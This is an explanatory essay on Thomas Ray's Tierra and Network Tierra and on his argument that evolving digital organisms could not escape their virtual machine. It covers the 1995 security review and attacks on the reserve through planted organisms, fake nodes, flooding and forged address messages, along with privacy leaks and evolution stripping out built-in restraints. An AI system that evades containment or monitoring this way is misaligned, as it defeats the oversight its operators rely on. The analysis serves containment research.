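# Containment arguments for digital evolution experiments, from Network Tierra to open-ended AI

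## What were Tierra and Network Tierra?

Tierra is a computer program in which small programs, called digital organisms, mutate, compete for processor time and memory, and evolve. Each organism is a string of computer instructions that copies itself, sometimes with errors. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware who had studied tropical rain forests for some fifteen years, wrote Tierra in the last months of 1989 and first ran it on 3 January 1990. Network Tierra is a later version that runs across many computers. In 1995, Ray proposed that volunteers across the internet run it so that the organisms could move between machines and keep evolving for years. He held that the organisms could never escape, because they ran only on a virtual computer that Tierra simulated.

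The work belongs to artificial life, a field whose researchers try to build systems with the properties of living things. Most evolutionary programs of the time scored each candidate against a goal chosen by the programmer and copied the ones that scored well. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, objected that such selection could never be as creative as natural selection. Tierra has no goal or score, and an organism leaves descendants only if its own instructions copy it before it dies. Artificial-life researchers still treat Tierra as a starting point. For example, *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), a paper on cooperation among self-copying programs, credits it with pioneering digital replicators.

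### A computer inside a computer

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer. The host is the real computer that runs this software, and native code is code that the host's processor executes directly. Tierra's organisms consist of instructions in Tierran, a language Ray invented that no real processor can execute directly, so they contain no native code. A fixed program called the interpreter reads an organism's instructions one at a time and carries them out on the host.

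Ray's 1992 working paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, includes the interpreter's main loop. Each organism has its own virtual processor, a small record in the host's memory that holds four working numbers (ax, bx, cx and dx), a short stack for storing others, an error flag, and a pointer to the next instruction. Suppose ax is 500 and the pointer leads to instruction number 8, "inc_a". The interpreter fetches the 8, looks it up in its list of 32 instructions, and runs the matching routine, which raises ax to 501. It then moves the pointer on by one and fetches the next instruction. Throughout this process, the host's processor executes only the interpreter's code, which treats the organism's 8 as data to look up.

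Escape here means that evolved code runs or acts on the host or the network by means other than the operations its designers allowed.

Ray also had a reason unrelated to safety for inventing a language. Changing a random bit of a working program in real machine code almost always breaks it. In his 1993 essay *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray recalled that most of the artificial-life researchers he consulted in New Mexico expected random mutation to produce only junk. He borrowed his remedies from molecular biology. Tierran has only 32 instructions, about the size of the genetic code's vocabulary, and none contains a number, so a mutation usually turns one meaningful instruction into another. In ordinary machine code, a jump instruction names an exact address, and the slightest damage to that address sends the program to the wrong place. A Tierran jump is instead followed by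 a short pattern of two kinds of blank instruction, such as 0 0 0 1. The interpreter searches outward for the nearest complementary pattern, 1 1 1 0, and continues from there. If it finds none, it sets the error flag and ignores the jump, and the program carries on.

### The soup, the ancestor and the reaper

The organisms live in the soup, a block of the host's memory that held about 60,000 instructions in most of the early runs. Ray thought of memory as territory and processor time as energy, since nothing in the soup changes unless a processor acts on it. The organisms take short turns at the processor. The experimenter can make the length of a turn proportional to the organism's length raised to some power. A power of one gives every organism the same time per instruction. A lower power, or equal turns for all, favors short organisms because they finish copying themselves sooner.

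A run begins with a single organism, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long. Ray wrote it to debug the simulator and gave it no ability except self-copying. It finds the patterns that mark its two ends and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then requests a free block of memory that long, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a virtual processor and makes it an independent organism. The first copy takes 839 steps, and each later one takes 813, because the mother does not measure itself again. An organism can write only in its own block and the one it is filling for its offspring, but it can read and execute other organisms' instructions.

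Copying without error would produce nothing except more ancestors, so Ray built in three sources of mutation:

- Background mutation flips one randomly chosen bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions that the system executes.
- Copying errors flip a bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that organisms copy.
- The instructions themselves are slightly unreliable, so that inc_a, for example, normally adds one but now and then adds two or nothing.

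After about 400,000 steps the soup is 80 per cent full, with about 375 organisms in it, and a routine that Ray named the reaper begins killing them. New organisms join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper kills whichever is at the top. An organism moves up a place when it makes an error and can move down a place when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions. Faulty organisms therefore die sooner than sound ones, though the chance of death generally rises with age. A dead organism loses its memory block and its turns at the processor, but its code stays in the soup.

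### The first runs

Ray did not expect much from the first night. He had planned to spend years redesigning the virtual machine and writing better organisms for it. He ran the program on a laptop that executed about 12 million Tierran instructions an hour and watched a bar chart of the population by size. As Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, tells it, copies of the ancestor filled the soup, and then organisms of 79 instructions appeared and overtook them. That much followed from the settings, which favoured short organisms. Then a bar began to grow far down the chart, for organisms only 45 instructions long. Ray believed that self-copying needed around 60 instructions at the least, so these should not have been able to reproduce. (He was wrong about the minimum too. Later runs produced a complete self-copier of 22.)

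The 45-instruction organisms were parasites, and Ray gives an example of how a single flipped bit can create one. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1 1 0 0 and its own end with 1 1 1 0. Flipping one bit in the first pattern makes it identical to the second. The mutant then mistakes the middle of its body for its end, measures itself at 45 instructions, and produces an offspring of that length, which lacks the copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce alone in the soup. But when it calls for a copying routine, the search for a matching pattern extends into neighbouring memory, a few hundred instructions in either direction. If an intact organism lies within range, the parasite executes that organism's routine to copy itself. Parasites multiplied until intact organisms became scarce, then died back because they had too few routines to use, and the two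 populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey.

Organisms that resisted parasites evolved next. Ray tested a 79-instruction type by placing a parasite between two specimens. The parasite reproduced for a while and then vanished, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. Some 51-instruction parasites later got past the resistance. Over about a billion steps, 80-instruction organisms then evolved that exploited parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, its registers were left holding their location and length, and from then on it spent its processor time copying them. These organisms drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants shrank to 61 instructions and could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Then 27-instruction cheaters appeared that sat between two such neighbours and intercepted the flow of execution. A billion steps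 takes about three and a half days at the laptop's speed. The first parasites typically appeared after only a few million steps.

Ray's design accounts for part of this. He wrote the ancestor by hand, though he told Levy, "I never had to write another creature." *Computational Life* (2024), a study of self-copying programs that arise without a handwritten ancestor, notes that Tierra and its successor Avida both started with one. Ray also let organisms execute one another's code, without which the parasites could not have existed, and he wrote that the instruction set and operating system determine which interactions between organisms are possible. But neither contains any reference to parasites, resistance or cheating, and Ray had not foreseen them.

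Two smaller results better show how closely a designer can predict such a system. In one run, an organism with a larger memory block got a longer turn at the processor. Ray found that an organism from the end of that run was 36 instructions long but requested blocks of 72, which doubled its share of processor time. Every step was a legal operation, so the organism had not escaped, but the rule had an effect that Ray had not intended. In other runs, Ray switched off all mutation, and evolution continued. Parasites copied so inaccurately that they moved pieces of code between organisms, and the rearranged genomes supplied the variation.

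### Why one computer was not enough

Ray's larger aim was a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, when, roughly 600 million years ago by his dating, a world of mostly single-celled life gave rise to large animals with many kinds of cell. By that standard Tierra disappointed him. In *Evolution of Complexity*, a retrospective from 2000, Ray wrote that after a long and rich period every run ends in permanent stasis, and that while the community as a whole might be said to grow more complex, the individual organisms generally do not. One exception was the organism with the doubled memory block, which had also evolved a copying loop that moved three instructions per pass instead of one, a technique human programmers use. Greater length did not reliably indicate greater complexity. One run that rewarded length produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions. The computer scientist Russell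 Standish measured complexity directly in a run that favoured neither long nor short organisms, and reported in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that the organisms grew longer without growing more complex. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, a review from 2005, argued that Tierra's organisms fail Ray's own definition of life, which requires evolution that keeps producing new forms.

Ray thought Tierra's environment did too little to favor complex organisms. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (1995), he explained that on a single machine, a program of twenty to sixty bytes that copies itself quickly will always beat a longer, cleverer one, which takes more time to copy and gains nothing from its cleverness. He wanted a large environment of partly separate habitats whose conditions differed and changed, so that an organism able to sense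 and respond would out-reproduce one that could only copy. The habitat had only to start the growth of complexity. Organisms would then add to it by adapting to each other, as they have in rain forest on white sand, where hundreds of thousands of species live on sand, air, water and sunlight and have adapted mostly to each other.

Ray estimated that a single computer big enough for this would have cost 300 million dollars, according to Slack's 1994 magazine profile, *Virtual Evolution*. The internet already had the size and variety, and much of its computing capacity sat idle at night.

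### The plan for the reserve

Ray wrote the proposal at the ATR laboratories, a research institute near Kyoto that had hired him in 1993. Thousands of people would install the Tierra program on their computers, called nodes, where it would run at low priority and use only idle processor time. New instructions would let organisms exchange messages and send their own code to other nodes. The *Network Tierra FAQ*, a page that Ray's project published for prospective volunteers, compares the result to the World Wide Web, where many people run servers that together form a space visitors can move through. The Tierra program itself stays where its owner installed it and does not copy itself or mutate.

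Organisms in Network Tierra get more processor time on a node whose user is asleep than on one whose user is typing, so Ray imagined that they might migrate around the planet each day to stay on its dark side. They can choose a destination using TPing, an instruction that queries another node and returns information including its speed and the number of organisms competing there (Ray, 1997, *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*). If every organism went to the best node, each would get very little time, so Ray also expected selection for ways of spreading out. He hoped that these pressures would favour multicellular organisms, meaning programs with several parts running at once, some gathering data from other nodes and others copying the genome.

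Ray asked volunteers for a long commitment. Nobody knew how long complex software would take to evolve, but he thought a few years would show whether the idea was promising. If it was, he thought the reserve should become a permanent part of the internet. Owners could stop the program whenever they liked, though this would be a local catastrophe for the organisms on that node. In return for taking part, they would get a viewing tool and, eventually, perhaps something useful. Ray did not want to steer evolution toward particular products, since a person who had seen only algae could not have set out to breed corn. Instead, biologists would explore the reserve, pick out organisms with promising behaviour, and domesticate them. He thought this was more likely to produce network agents than accounting software. Before sale, breeders would "neuter" the organisms so that they could no longer reproduce,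 and users would run them without mutation. At that stage, engineers might also translate them from Tierran into code that ran directly on the host, to make them faster.

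## Why did Ray say escape was impossible?

Ray told prospective volunteers that the organisms could not escape. Safety had shaped Tierra's design from the start, because Ray's first plan offered much weaker protection.

### From a barred computer to an imaginary one

In 1989, Ray intended to evolve native code, with organisms living directly in the memory of a personal computer and competing for space there. As he recalled in 1993, he had already written a program that copied itself on a real machine, and he later translated it into Tierran. According to Levy, Ray planned to contain the organisms physically, using an isolated PC labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port, through which the PC could exchange data with other machines.

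Containment works only while people respect it. A careless or malicious person might still have moved an organism to another computer, where it could have run. Levy imagines one reaching the shared mainframes on the Delaware campus, infecting other users' jobs and spreading to the internet. A program had already spread this way in November 1988, when a Cornell student released the Internet Worm, which copied itself from machine to machine. Unlike the worm, Ray's organisms would have evolved, and selection would have favoured the variants that were hardest to remove, much as DDT left behind the insects that could survive it.

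The alternative came from Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, two of the artificial-life researchers Ray visited at Los Alamos in October 1989. They started from Alan Turing's insight that any digital computer can imitate any other. Ray could invent a computer, simulate it inside a real one, and write his organisms in a language that worked only in the simulation. Anyone who smuggled them out on a disk would have only meaningless numbers. Because the organisms' language kept them from running outside the simulation, guarding the PC no longer mattered much.

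The claim that Langton and Farmer advised Ray on containment comes from Levy. Ray's 1993 essay describes the same visit and mentions the group's doubts about mutating ordinary code, but not their containment advice. It lists Levy's book in its references and doesn't dispute the story. *Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell, 1995), a magazine article about self-copying programs, presents the change as Ray's own decision but gives the same motive, that the risk of accidentally releasing the organisms seemed too great.

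### The danger Ray had in mind

Ray (1995), in *The Virtual Computer*, gives three reasons for not evolving native code. He considered the most urgent to be that evolution might produce viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. His two practical reasons were that native organisms would become obsolete along with their hardware, and that ordinary machine code might be too fragile to evolve much at all. Ray conceded that this fragility could make the other two reasons moot.

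Changing code was a threat because it could evade antivirus programs. As Dibbell explains, a typical one searched the computer for fragments of code from known viruses. If a virus altered the fragment when it copied itself, the search would miss it. A Bulgarian programmer known as Dark Avenger had already devised viruses that randomly rearranged part of their code with every copy. In 1993, the physicist Mark Ludwig published a tool that went further and let a virus pass a successful disguise on to its offspring. Ludwig reported that the resulting viruses easily evaded existing scanners. Selection could therefore act on native code, at least in this narrow way. However, these viruses varied in ways that their programmers had prepared, whereas Tierra's mutations flip bits anywhere in an organism.

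In *Living Together*, posted in 1995, Ray called it "highly unlikely" that digital organisms would spread across the network like the Internet Worm and evolve defences against every attempt to remove them. He reasoned that normal machine languages were probably too brittle to support evolution, but admitted that nobody had tested this. Ray (1996) adds in *The Virtual Machine* that even if evolved native programs spread to other computers of the same kind, they would probably stop evolving there, and perhaps stop reproducing, unless someone had modified those computers in the same way as the original.

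As a precaution, Ray wanted researchers to confine freely evolving artificial entities "at least until their real potential is well understood". He also urged anyone close to building self-copying robots or molecules to move the work to specialized facilities, and he expected each technology to need its own form of containment.

### The argument in six premises

Ray gave his fullest account of why the organisms could not escape in *Containment* (1995), the closing section of his proposal for the reserve. He wrote it as continuous prose. Separated into premises, with the conclusion that each one supports, it runs as follows:

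1. On any real machine, an organism is only data. Nobody has ever built the computer whose language it uses. Ray compared it to a Macintosh program on an IBM PC, and to the figures in a spreadsheet, which do not start copying themselves. If an organism somehow reached an outside computer, it would do nothing there.
2. The interpreter carries out every action. An organism can therefore do nothing for which Ray and his colleagues have not written a routine.
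3. The interpreter does not evolve. Mutation alters the contents of the soup and leaves the Tierra program alone, so the range of possible actions stays the same however long evolution continues.
4. Messages between nodes are inert. An organism crosses the internet as a string of bytes that no machine along the way executes, so it can do no damage in transit.
5. Organisms reach only participating nodes, and they cannot sense real machines or the real network. People who have not volunteered will therefore never receive one.
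6. Tierra caps each organism's traffic, so a mutant cannot flood the network.

The cap on traffic addresses a different danger from the other safeguards. An organism that sends a million permitted messages has not escaped, since every message goes out through a routine that Ray's team wrote for the purpose, but it could slow the network for people who have nothing to do with Tierra. A virtual machine does not prevent this kind of harm through permitted channels, because the virtual machine itself sends the messages.

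When Ray explained Tierra's safety briefly, he usually relied on the claim that organisms are only data. That claim is enough for computers that do not run Tierra. On a volunteer's computer, however, the Tierra program reads the organism's bytes and acts on them, and some of them cause it to send messages across the internet. To reassure volunteers, Ray needed his claims that the interpreter performs every action and that evolution cannot change it.

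### The comparison with e-mail

Ray's main illustration in *Containment* is e-mail. Computers all over the network run a mail program that can send data to any of the others. The people who write the messages are, in Ray's words, "completely out of control", and some of them are malicious. Yet their messages do not cause problems on the network, because they are just data and the program that carries them is well behaved. In Tierra, wild digital organisms replace the people, and the Tierra program replaces the mail program. Ray concluded that the Tierra program would be as well behaved as the mail program, since neither program evolves.

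The comparison is a reply to people who assumed that an unpredictable organism must make the network unpredictable. Ray could accept that nobody knew what the organisms would become, because his argument depended on how the programs at either end handled the bytes.

Those programs already existed in an early form. Agnès Charrel, a French engineering student, worked on them at ATR under Ray's direction from August 1994 to January 1995. *Tierra Network Version* (Charrel, 1995) describes a handful of message types. One, the migration message, carries an organism, two carry TPing requests and replies, and others announce that a node has joined or is leaving. Every message begins with a number that identifies its type. In a migration message, the organism's code follows as an array of bytes. Tierra composes the message and the host's ordinary networking software writes the address on the outside,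 rather than the organism doing either.

### One migration, step by step

When an organism has finished copying itself and is about to send the offspring to another node, it first puts a number in one of its registers as the destination address. Internet addresses were 32 bits long, so the number can be any pattern of 32 ones and zeros, including one that mutation has scrambled. The organism then executes the "divide" instruction, and the interpreter looks up the routine for that instruction.

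Each node keeps a list of the participating nodes it knows about. *Network Instructions* (Ray, 1997) explains that the system replaces the requested address with the listed address that differs from it in the fewest bits. The number of differing bits is called the Hamming distance.

A toy version with eight-bit addresses shows how the rule works. The organism requests 10110100, and the list contains three nodes:

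| Listed node | Bits that differ from 10110100 |
|---|---|
| 10110001 | 2 |
| 00110100 | 1 |
| 11001011 | 7 |

If an organism requests 10110100, its offspring goes to 00110100. Even if 10110100 is the real address of a bank's computer that does not run Tierra, that computer receives nothing from the organism. If a mutation flips the last bit of the request, it becomes 10110101. This differs from 10110001 in one bit and from 00110100 in two, so the offspring goes to 10110001 instead, which is also a listed node. Each of the roughly 4.3 billion possible 32-bit requests likewise leads to a listed node. The rule also suits evolution because no request is invalid, and in this it resembles Tierra's rule for jumps.

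Once it has chosen the node, Tierra copies the offspring's bytes into a message and passes it to the host's networking software. It then frees the offspring's memory and overwrites the code there with random instructions. On the receiving node, in the version Charrel describes, Tierra checks for messages between the organisms' turns at the processor. If the number at the front of a message identifies it as a migration, Tierra places the bytes in its own soup, where they become a living organism again. Neither host's processor ever executes the offspring's bytes directly.

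The *Network Tierra FAQ* calls this arrangement "protected network addresses" and compares it to protected memory. On a computer that runs several programs at once, the operating system gives each program indirect access to its own part of memory, so it cannot overwrite its neighbours. Tierra treats the network the same way. An organism supplies an address, but the Tierra program determines where the message goes. The rule applies to TPing requests as well as to migration, so an organism cannot even query a machine that is not on the list. Organisms had even less freedom in the first network version, where they specified a position in the list when they sent a TPing, and Tierra chose their destination at random when they migrated.

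Choosing the nearest address guarantees only that organisms stay on the list. For them to reach only volunteers, the list must also contain only volunteers' machines. In *IP Address Map*, a page from 1997, Ray describes how a node maintains its list. When Tierra starts, it reads a file of known nodes. After every million instructions, it sends a TPing to each of them and removes any node that has not answered for 24 hours. It also adds any machine that sends it a message of any kind. In practice, a "participating node" is therefore a machine that is in the file or has contacted a Tierra node. A computer whose owner has nothing to do with Tierra would not normally meet either condition.

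### What the organisms could sense

*Containment* also claims that the organisms could not sense real machines or the real network. Taken literally, this was wrong, and the experiment would have had little point if it had been right. Ray (1998) explains that an organism learns from TPing a node's speed and crowding, the size of its soup, the round-trip time of a request in milliseconds, and the time on its clock. The speed falls when the host's user is working, and the round-trip time is a property of the real network. In *OS*, Ray (1997) also mentions a flag for the host's type of operating system, in case organisms adapted to the differences between types, but he marked that idea "questionable". Charrel explains that the team supplied as many facts as it could because nobody knew which would prove useful to the organisms.

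An organism could therefore detect a good deal about real computers, and Ray hoped that it would evolve to do so. But it could not examine them directly, because the interpreter took the measurements and supplied a fixed set of numbers. According to the FAQ, which states the restriction more accurately than *Containment* does, organisms can use the block of memory that Tierra makes available but cannot reach the host's other memory or its disk. Ray's conclusion about escape needs only this narrower claim.

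### The cap on traffic

Ray was least certain about network traffic. In *Containment*, he wrote that nobody yet knew how much the nodes would generate. He promised "hard limits" on how much each organism could communicate, to stop mutants from "spewing to the net", and said that his team would monitor the load as the experiments began. If the load proved significant, they could make organisms give up resources, presumably processor time, to use the network, so that those that used it less would leave more offspring.

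These were plans, whereas the interpreter had been running for five years. Limiting each organism's messages also doesn't limit the total number sent. If Tierra allowed every organism ten messages an hour, a soup of 375 organisms could still send 3,750 an hour from a single node, and Ray wanted thousands of nodes.

Charrel also worried about total traffic. If many organisms each queried many nodes, she wrote, traffic could quickly "grow out of hand" and in the worst case bring Tierra down. Her remedy was for each node to store the replies. The first query about a distant node crosses the network, and Tierra then gives later organisms the stored reply. If all 375 organisms in a soup query the same node, one request crosses the network instead of 375. To keep the stored replies reasonably fresh, each node attaches its own current figures to every message it sends. The organisms cannot distinguish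 a stored reply from one sent over the network. Storage saves traffic only as long as they accept stored replies.

### From "merely data" to "absolute security"

Ray's central claim changed little over the years, but he came to state it more strongly. In 1992, the University of Delaware's magazine reported his view that outside the simulator the organisms were just data, no riskier than a text file. Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992) also quotes his definition of a virtual computer as one "that could exist but doesn't". Someone could therefore build that computer or, more simply, install Tierra, whose code Ray gave away, so the organisms can run wherever people choose to run the simulator.

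In *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (1994), Ray went further. He wrote that the creatures "can not escape" because they run only on a virtual computer with its own machine language, and he called that computer "effectively a containment facility". The phrase had once been the label on a PC with metal bars. In *Containment* (1995), he dropped the "effectively". In *The Virtual Machine* (July 1996), he wrote that the system "provides absolute security", though his reason was still the one he gave in 1992. In the meantime, a security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, had taken part in a review of the project, and participants in a 1995 workshop had agreed unanimously that escape was not a realistic possibility.

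Ray's most guarded statement, *Living Together*, is dated August 1995 on his website, eight months after he wrote that the creatures could not escape. It repeats that digital organisms are merely data outside their virtual machines, but adds that confined organisms are not necessarily harmless. Ray argued that evolution remains selfish and that the interests of confined organisms may conflict with those of people, so he wanted to restrict which peripheral devices an evolving system can access. His example came from the film *Terminator 2*, in which military computers become conscious and defend themselves with the nuclear arsenal, a peripheral their designers had given them. On this view, safety depends on what the designers connect to the virtual machine as well as on the virtual machine itself. Network Tierra connected its virtual machine to the internet, though only through the few routines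 that Ray's team had written.

Ray's strongest wording may owe something to his audience. The reserve needed volunteers, and people kept asking about escape. Ray told Dibbell that his explanation "quiets the nervous people", though some still looked nervous afterward. Danny Hillis, whose company Thinking Machines had supported Ray's work, expected the main obstacle to be political because he thought many computer owners would refuse to give even idle processor time to a program that was of no use to them. An administrator deciding whether to take part would find "absolute security" more reassuring than a list of conditions.

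The software's manual, Ray's *Tierra.doc* (1998), makes a more modest claim. It describes the program as a research-grade implementation under rapid development that "may not be completely bug free". Its licence disclaims responsibility for the consequences of using it, "no matter how awful", even if they arise from flaws in the software. Such disclaimers are common, and neither passage mentions escape, but both concern the program that Ray relied on to carry out every organism's instructions and keep every message on the list.

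## What did the 1995 security review find?

In March 1995, Ray told prospective volunteers that Sun Microsystems, a computer manufacturer, had hired an independent expert to review the project's security. The expert was Tsutomu Shimomura of the San Diego Supercomputer Center, who had become famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick. The review was a discussion at the first Tierra workshop, held at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. Ray wrote up the workshop in his *1995 Tierra Workshop Report*, dated 1 August.

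Eleven people attended, most of them programmers who wanted to adapt Tierra to different kinds of computer. Ray's list of participants, *Who*, has "security" beside only two names, Shimomura and Julia Menapace, who came with him. Sun paid for Shimomura and for one of its own employees, Jan Hauser. Ray drafted the report of the discussion and revised it after comments from eight participants, but he does not name Shimomura or Menapace among them.

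### Shimomura's three levels

As Ray (1995) reports in *Security*, Shimomura began with some general remarks. The designers of a system must first decide what they want it to accomplish and what they want to disallow. After that, Shimomura distinguished three levels, which Tierra's rule about network addresses can illustrate:

- The security policy is what the designers want. Ray wanted organisms to reach only computers whose owners had volunteered.
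- The design and code are what the designers think they have built. Ray's team wrote a routine that replaces any address an organism requests with the nearest one on a list of known nodes.
- Testing, or "assurance", establishes what the system really does. A tester might send a node damaged or hostile messages and watch where its organisms go.

Shimomura included testing because it is sometimes very difficult to prove that a system does what its designers think it does. Ray's argument that escape was impossible rests almost entirely on the system's design. He explained how the interpreter and the messages worked and inferred what organisms could not do.

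Ray (1995), in *A network experiment*, explains that he had asked institutions around the world for computers so that Shimomura would have a running network to experiment on. Seven institutions in the United States, Europe and Japan offered 130 machines, more than Ray needed. But Shimomura did not want to experiment during the workshop, and Ray does not say why. Shimomura also had only a general understanding of Tierra. The review was therefore an experienced outsider's first reaction to the design.

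A fuller review may have followed, but the project's workshop reports contain no sign of one. The 1995 report has no separate section of test results. The only section on security in Ray's *Second Tierra Workshop Report* (1996) describes a participant's attempts to take over the reserve. Shimomura did not attend the second workshop.

### A free supercomputer

Shimomura identified two security problems peculiar to Tierra. One was that people might want to use the network for their own work. Tierra's virtual machine is a general-purpose computer that can in principle carry out any computation, so a large Tierra network might become the largest general-purpose computer in the world.

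Someone could write an organism that copied itself better than the wild ones and also performed a computation for its author. Once released into the reserve, it would multiply and might evolve to do the computation better. Ray compared the result to cutting down a rain forest to plant bananas, because the ecology would be lost. If volunteers objected to the computation, as they might to breaking codes, he compared it to planting cocaine.

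None of this would require an escape, because the planted organism would use only permitted instructions and the interpreter would carry them out correctly. The containment Ray described limits what an organism can do to the host, but not what it can calculate or for whom. Ray had compared wild organisms to the unpredictable people who write e-mail messages, whereas Shimomura was concerned about unpredictable people writing the organisms themselves.

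Ray replied that domesticated organisms do not survive in the wild, and that bananas planted in a rain forest die. An organism that calculated for someone else would carry a burden that its competitors did not. Suppose wild organisms double in number every 800 steps and burdened ones every 880, and the reaper kills both kinds at the same rate. After 8,800 steps, the wild population has doubled eleven times and the burdened one ten times, so the ratio of burdened to wild organisms is half what it was at the start. After 88,000 steps, it is about a thousandth of what it was at the start. Selection could also favor a mutant that lost the calculating code but kept the copying code. The mutant would out-reproduce its parent, and the reserve would fill with organisms that did nothing for the intruder.

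Some participants disagreed. They thought a talented programmer might design an organism that competed successfully and kept calculating despite mutation, at least long enough to finish the job. Ray does not record a specific design, but a programmer could, for example, make the copying routine depend on a number produced by the calculation, so that a mutant without the calculation could not reproduce. The size of the handicap would also depend on Tierra's settings. If organisms get processor time in proportion to their length, copying extra code is no disadvantage, although the time spent running it is still lost. The dissenters conceded that the task would be hard but said it would be fun to try, which is a reason to expect attempts.

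Ray himself then suggested an easier attack. Someone could set up fake nodes that flooded the reserve with planted organisms. Selection would still work against these organisms, but the fake nodes would replace them as fast as they died. Everyone agreed that flooding could take over the reserve, though most felt it would be very difficult and might not yield a useful computation.

The group proposed monitoring tools that could recognise a flood of organisms so that the operators could respond. Organisms planted in small numbers would be much harder, perhaps impossible, to detect. The best idea was to look for the messages an intruder would need to collect the results, since a calculation spread over thousands of computers is of little use until someone gathers the answers.

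### How a fake node could join

Ray's account of the workshop does not explain how a fake node would get into the network, but the software made this easy. When a machine sends a node a message, the node adds that machine to its address list. In the version Charrel describes, the node checks only whether the address is already there. A fake node could therefore join by sending a single message, and that message could contain a planted organism.

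Once listed, the fake node would also receive wild organisms, because the rule confining organisms to listed addresses treats every listed address as legitimate. It could attract more of them by answering TPing requests with false figures that made it look, for example, very fast and almost empty. The network identifies a node by its internet address and a port number, which distinguishes programs on the same computer. One computer could therefore pose as several nodes by using several port numbers.

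The list had another weakness, which Ray's account of the discussion does not mention. When a node starts up, it announces its address to known nodes. In Charrel's version, the receiving node adds that address to its list without confirming that a Tierra program is running there. A malicious sender could announce somebody else's address, and Tierra nodes would then send TPing requests and organisms to the computer of a person who had never volunteered. The organisms would be inert there, so they would not have escaped, but Ray had promised that only participating nodes would receive them. Tierra later adopted a rule of dropping silent machines after 24 hours, but another false announcement could have put the address back on the list.

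A node that is shutting down sends a farewell message containing its address, and the other nodes delete that address from their lists. A false farewell message could make them delete a node that was still running.

These attacks follow from the procedures Charrel describes, and there is no record that anyone tried them. They show that the promise to reach only volunteers depended on every machine that could message a Tierra node sending only truthful messages. A person with an ordinary computer could forge an announcement, but an evolved organism could not, because the Tierra program composes all of an organism's messages.

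### Askenazi's attempts

Manor Askenazi, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, took up the challenge of converting the reserve to industrial use. He was not interested in fake nodes and preferred Shimomura's idea of releasing handmade organisms, which he considered more elegant (Ray 1996, *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra*).

Askenazi planned to first release highly optimised organisms that only copied themselves, and did so faster than any wild organism. After driving out the wild population, they would kill themselves and leave the soup empty. Organisms carrying the application code, which were too slow to win a direct competition, could then move in.

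The plan failed because, before the first organisms had finished clearing the ground, they evolved to stop killing themselves. A mutant whose instruction to die is broken keeps reproducing after the others have died. At the copying-error rates of Tierra's early runs, roughly one in 31 to one in 12 of an 80-instruction organism's offspring would have inherited an error, and a full soup would have contained a dozen or more new mutants in each generation. Most would still have died as instructed, but a single healthy mutant that didn't could have refilled the soup.

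This result weakly supports Ray's prediction that evolution would remove behaviour that served only the intruder. The support is weak because suicide is about the worst handicap an organism can have, whereas a small calculation might take up only a few per cent of its time. Askenazi was also one person trying one approach, and Ray reported only that it had not succeeded "so far". Nobody reported trying the flooding attack, which everyone at the first workshop had considered feasible.

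If evolution can remove an instruction to die, it can also remove any other restraint that a designer writes into the organisms, such as an instruction to send few messages. Safety restraints therefore need to be in the Tierra program, which does not evolve.

### What TPing revealed about users

Shimomura's other concern was privacy. The figures that TPing returns include a node's speed, which falls when the owner is working. Anyone who collected these figures might work out whether people were at their computers and what hours they kept. The workshop concluded that some potential users might find this unacceptable.

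The leak also contradicts *Containment*, which says that organisms could not sense real machines. Ray wanted the organisms to respond to people's working habits, and a person could learn just as much about those habits from the figures that made this possible.

A later change made the signal clearer. Ray (1998), in *Network Tierra*, explains that Tierra went to sleep whenever somebody touched the keyboard or mouse and did not wake until ten minutes after the last touch. This kept Tierra out of the owner's way, but it also meant that if Tierra was running, nobody had touched the computer for at least ten minutes, which might be useful to a burglar or hacker.

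An observer could get the figures without writing an organism, just by joining the network or pretending to join, because every node attached its own figures to every message it sent. Ray's account of *Mark Meadows' Presentation of the VRML Visualization of the Tierra Network* (1996) describes another route, through a tool that Meadows and James Waldrop had built to display the network in a web browser. A Tierra node e-mailed its complete collection of TPing data to a script, which converted the data for display. The project was therefore sending the figures outside the Tierra network within about a year of the first workshop, although Ray does not say whether the display showed each machine's speed.

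The participants in the first workshop did not propose removing the speed figure, which organisms needed to choose a destination. They reasoned that security depends on what the user finds acceptable, so they recommended that Tierra's documentation describe both the privacy risk and the risk of takeover and let people decide for themselves. They saw no need to document risks common to all network software. For those risks, they aimed to make Tierra as secure as typical internet programs of the day, a more modest standard than the "absolute security" that Ray claimed for the virtual machine a year later.

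### Why nobody feared escape

The participants spent their time on takeover and privacy, although the most common fear about the project was that organisms would escape and run wild on the internet. *Security* addresses escape in its final paragraph. Nobody at the workshop considered it a realistic possibility, and there was "unanimous agreement" that it was not a security issue. Ray's reason is that the organisms "are securely confined within the virtual net of virtual machines".

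That reason is a short version of Ray's own argument, and he reports no experiment or code inspection to support it. The agreement is still some evidence for the argument, because Shimomura was there to look for weaknesses, had no stake in Tierra's success that Ray mentions, and readily found two problems that Ray's proposal had not addressed. If the basic idea of confining programs to an imaginary computer had an obvious mistake, Shimomura would probably have noticed it. The group also included Charles Ofria and Titus Brown, who worked on Tierra's successor Avida and so knew this kind of software well.

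But a mistake in the code would have been much harder to notice in a discussion. The network version was also unfinished. Ray (1995) described it in *Tom & Kurt's lecture* as still "being implemented", so the participants were partly judging software that did not yet exist. Charrel, who had worked on it until January, admitted that the existing code was much messier than the report made it look, partly because three people had been editing the same files. Charrel also warned that if a user made a mistake when adding an address to a node's list, Tierra would crash the next time it read the file. Such a crash is not an escape, but it is behavior the designers did not intend, and nobody at the workshop tested for more serious cases.

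## What happened when the organisms ran across real networks?

Between May 1996 and November 1997, Ray's team at ATR tested Network Tierra on four to about 150 machines spread over Japan, the United States and Europe. Nobody reported an escape, but mutants and faults in Tierra itself generated enough permitted messages to congest real networks.

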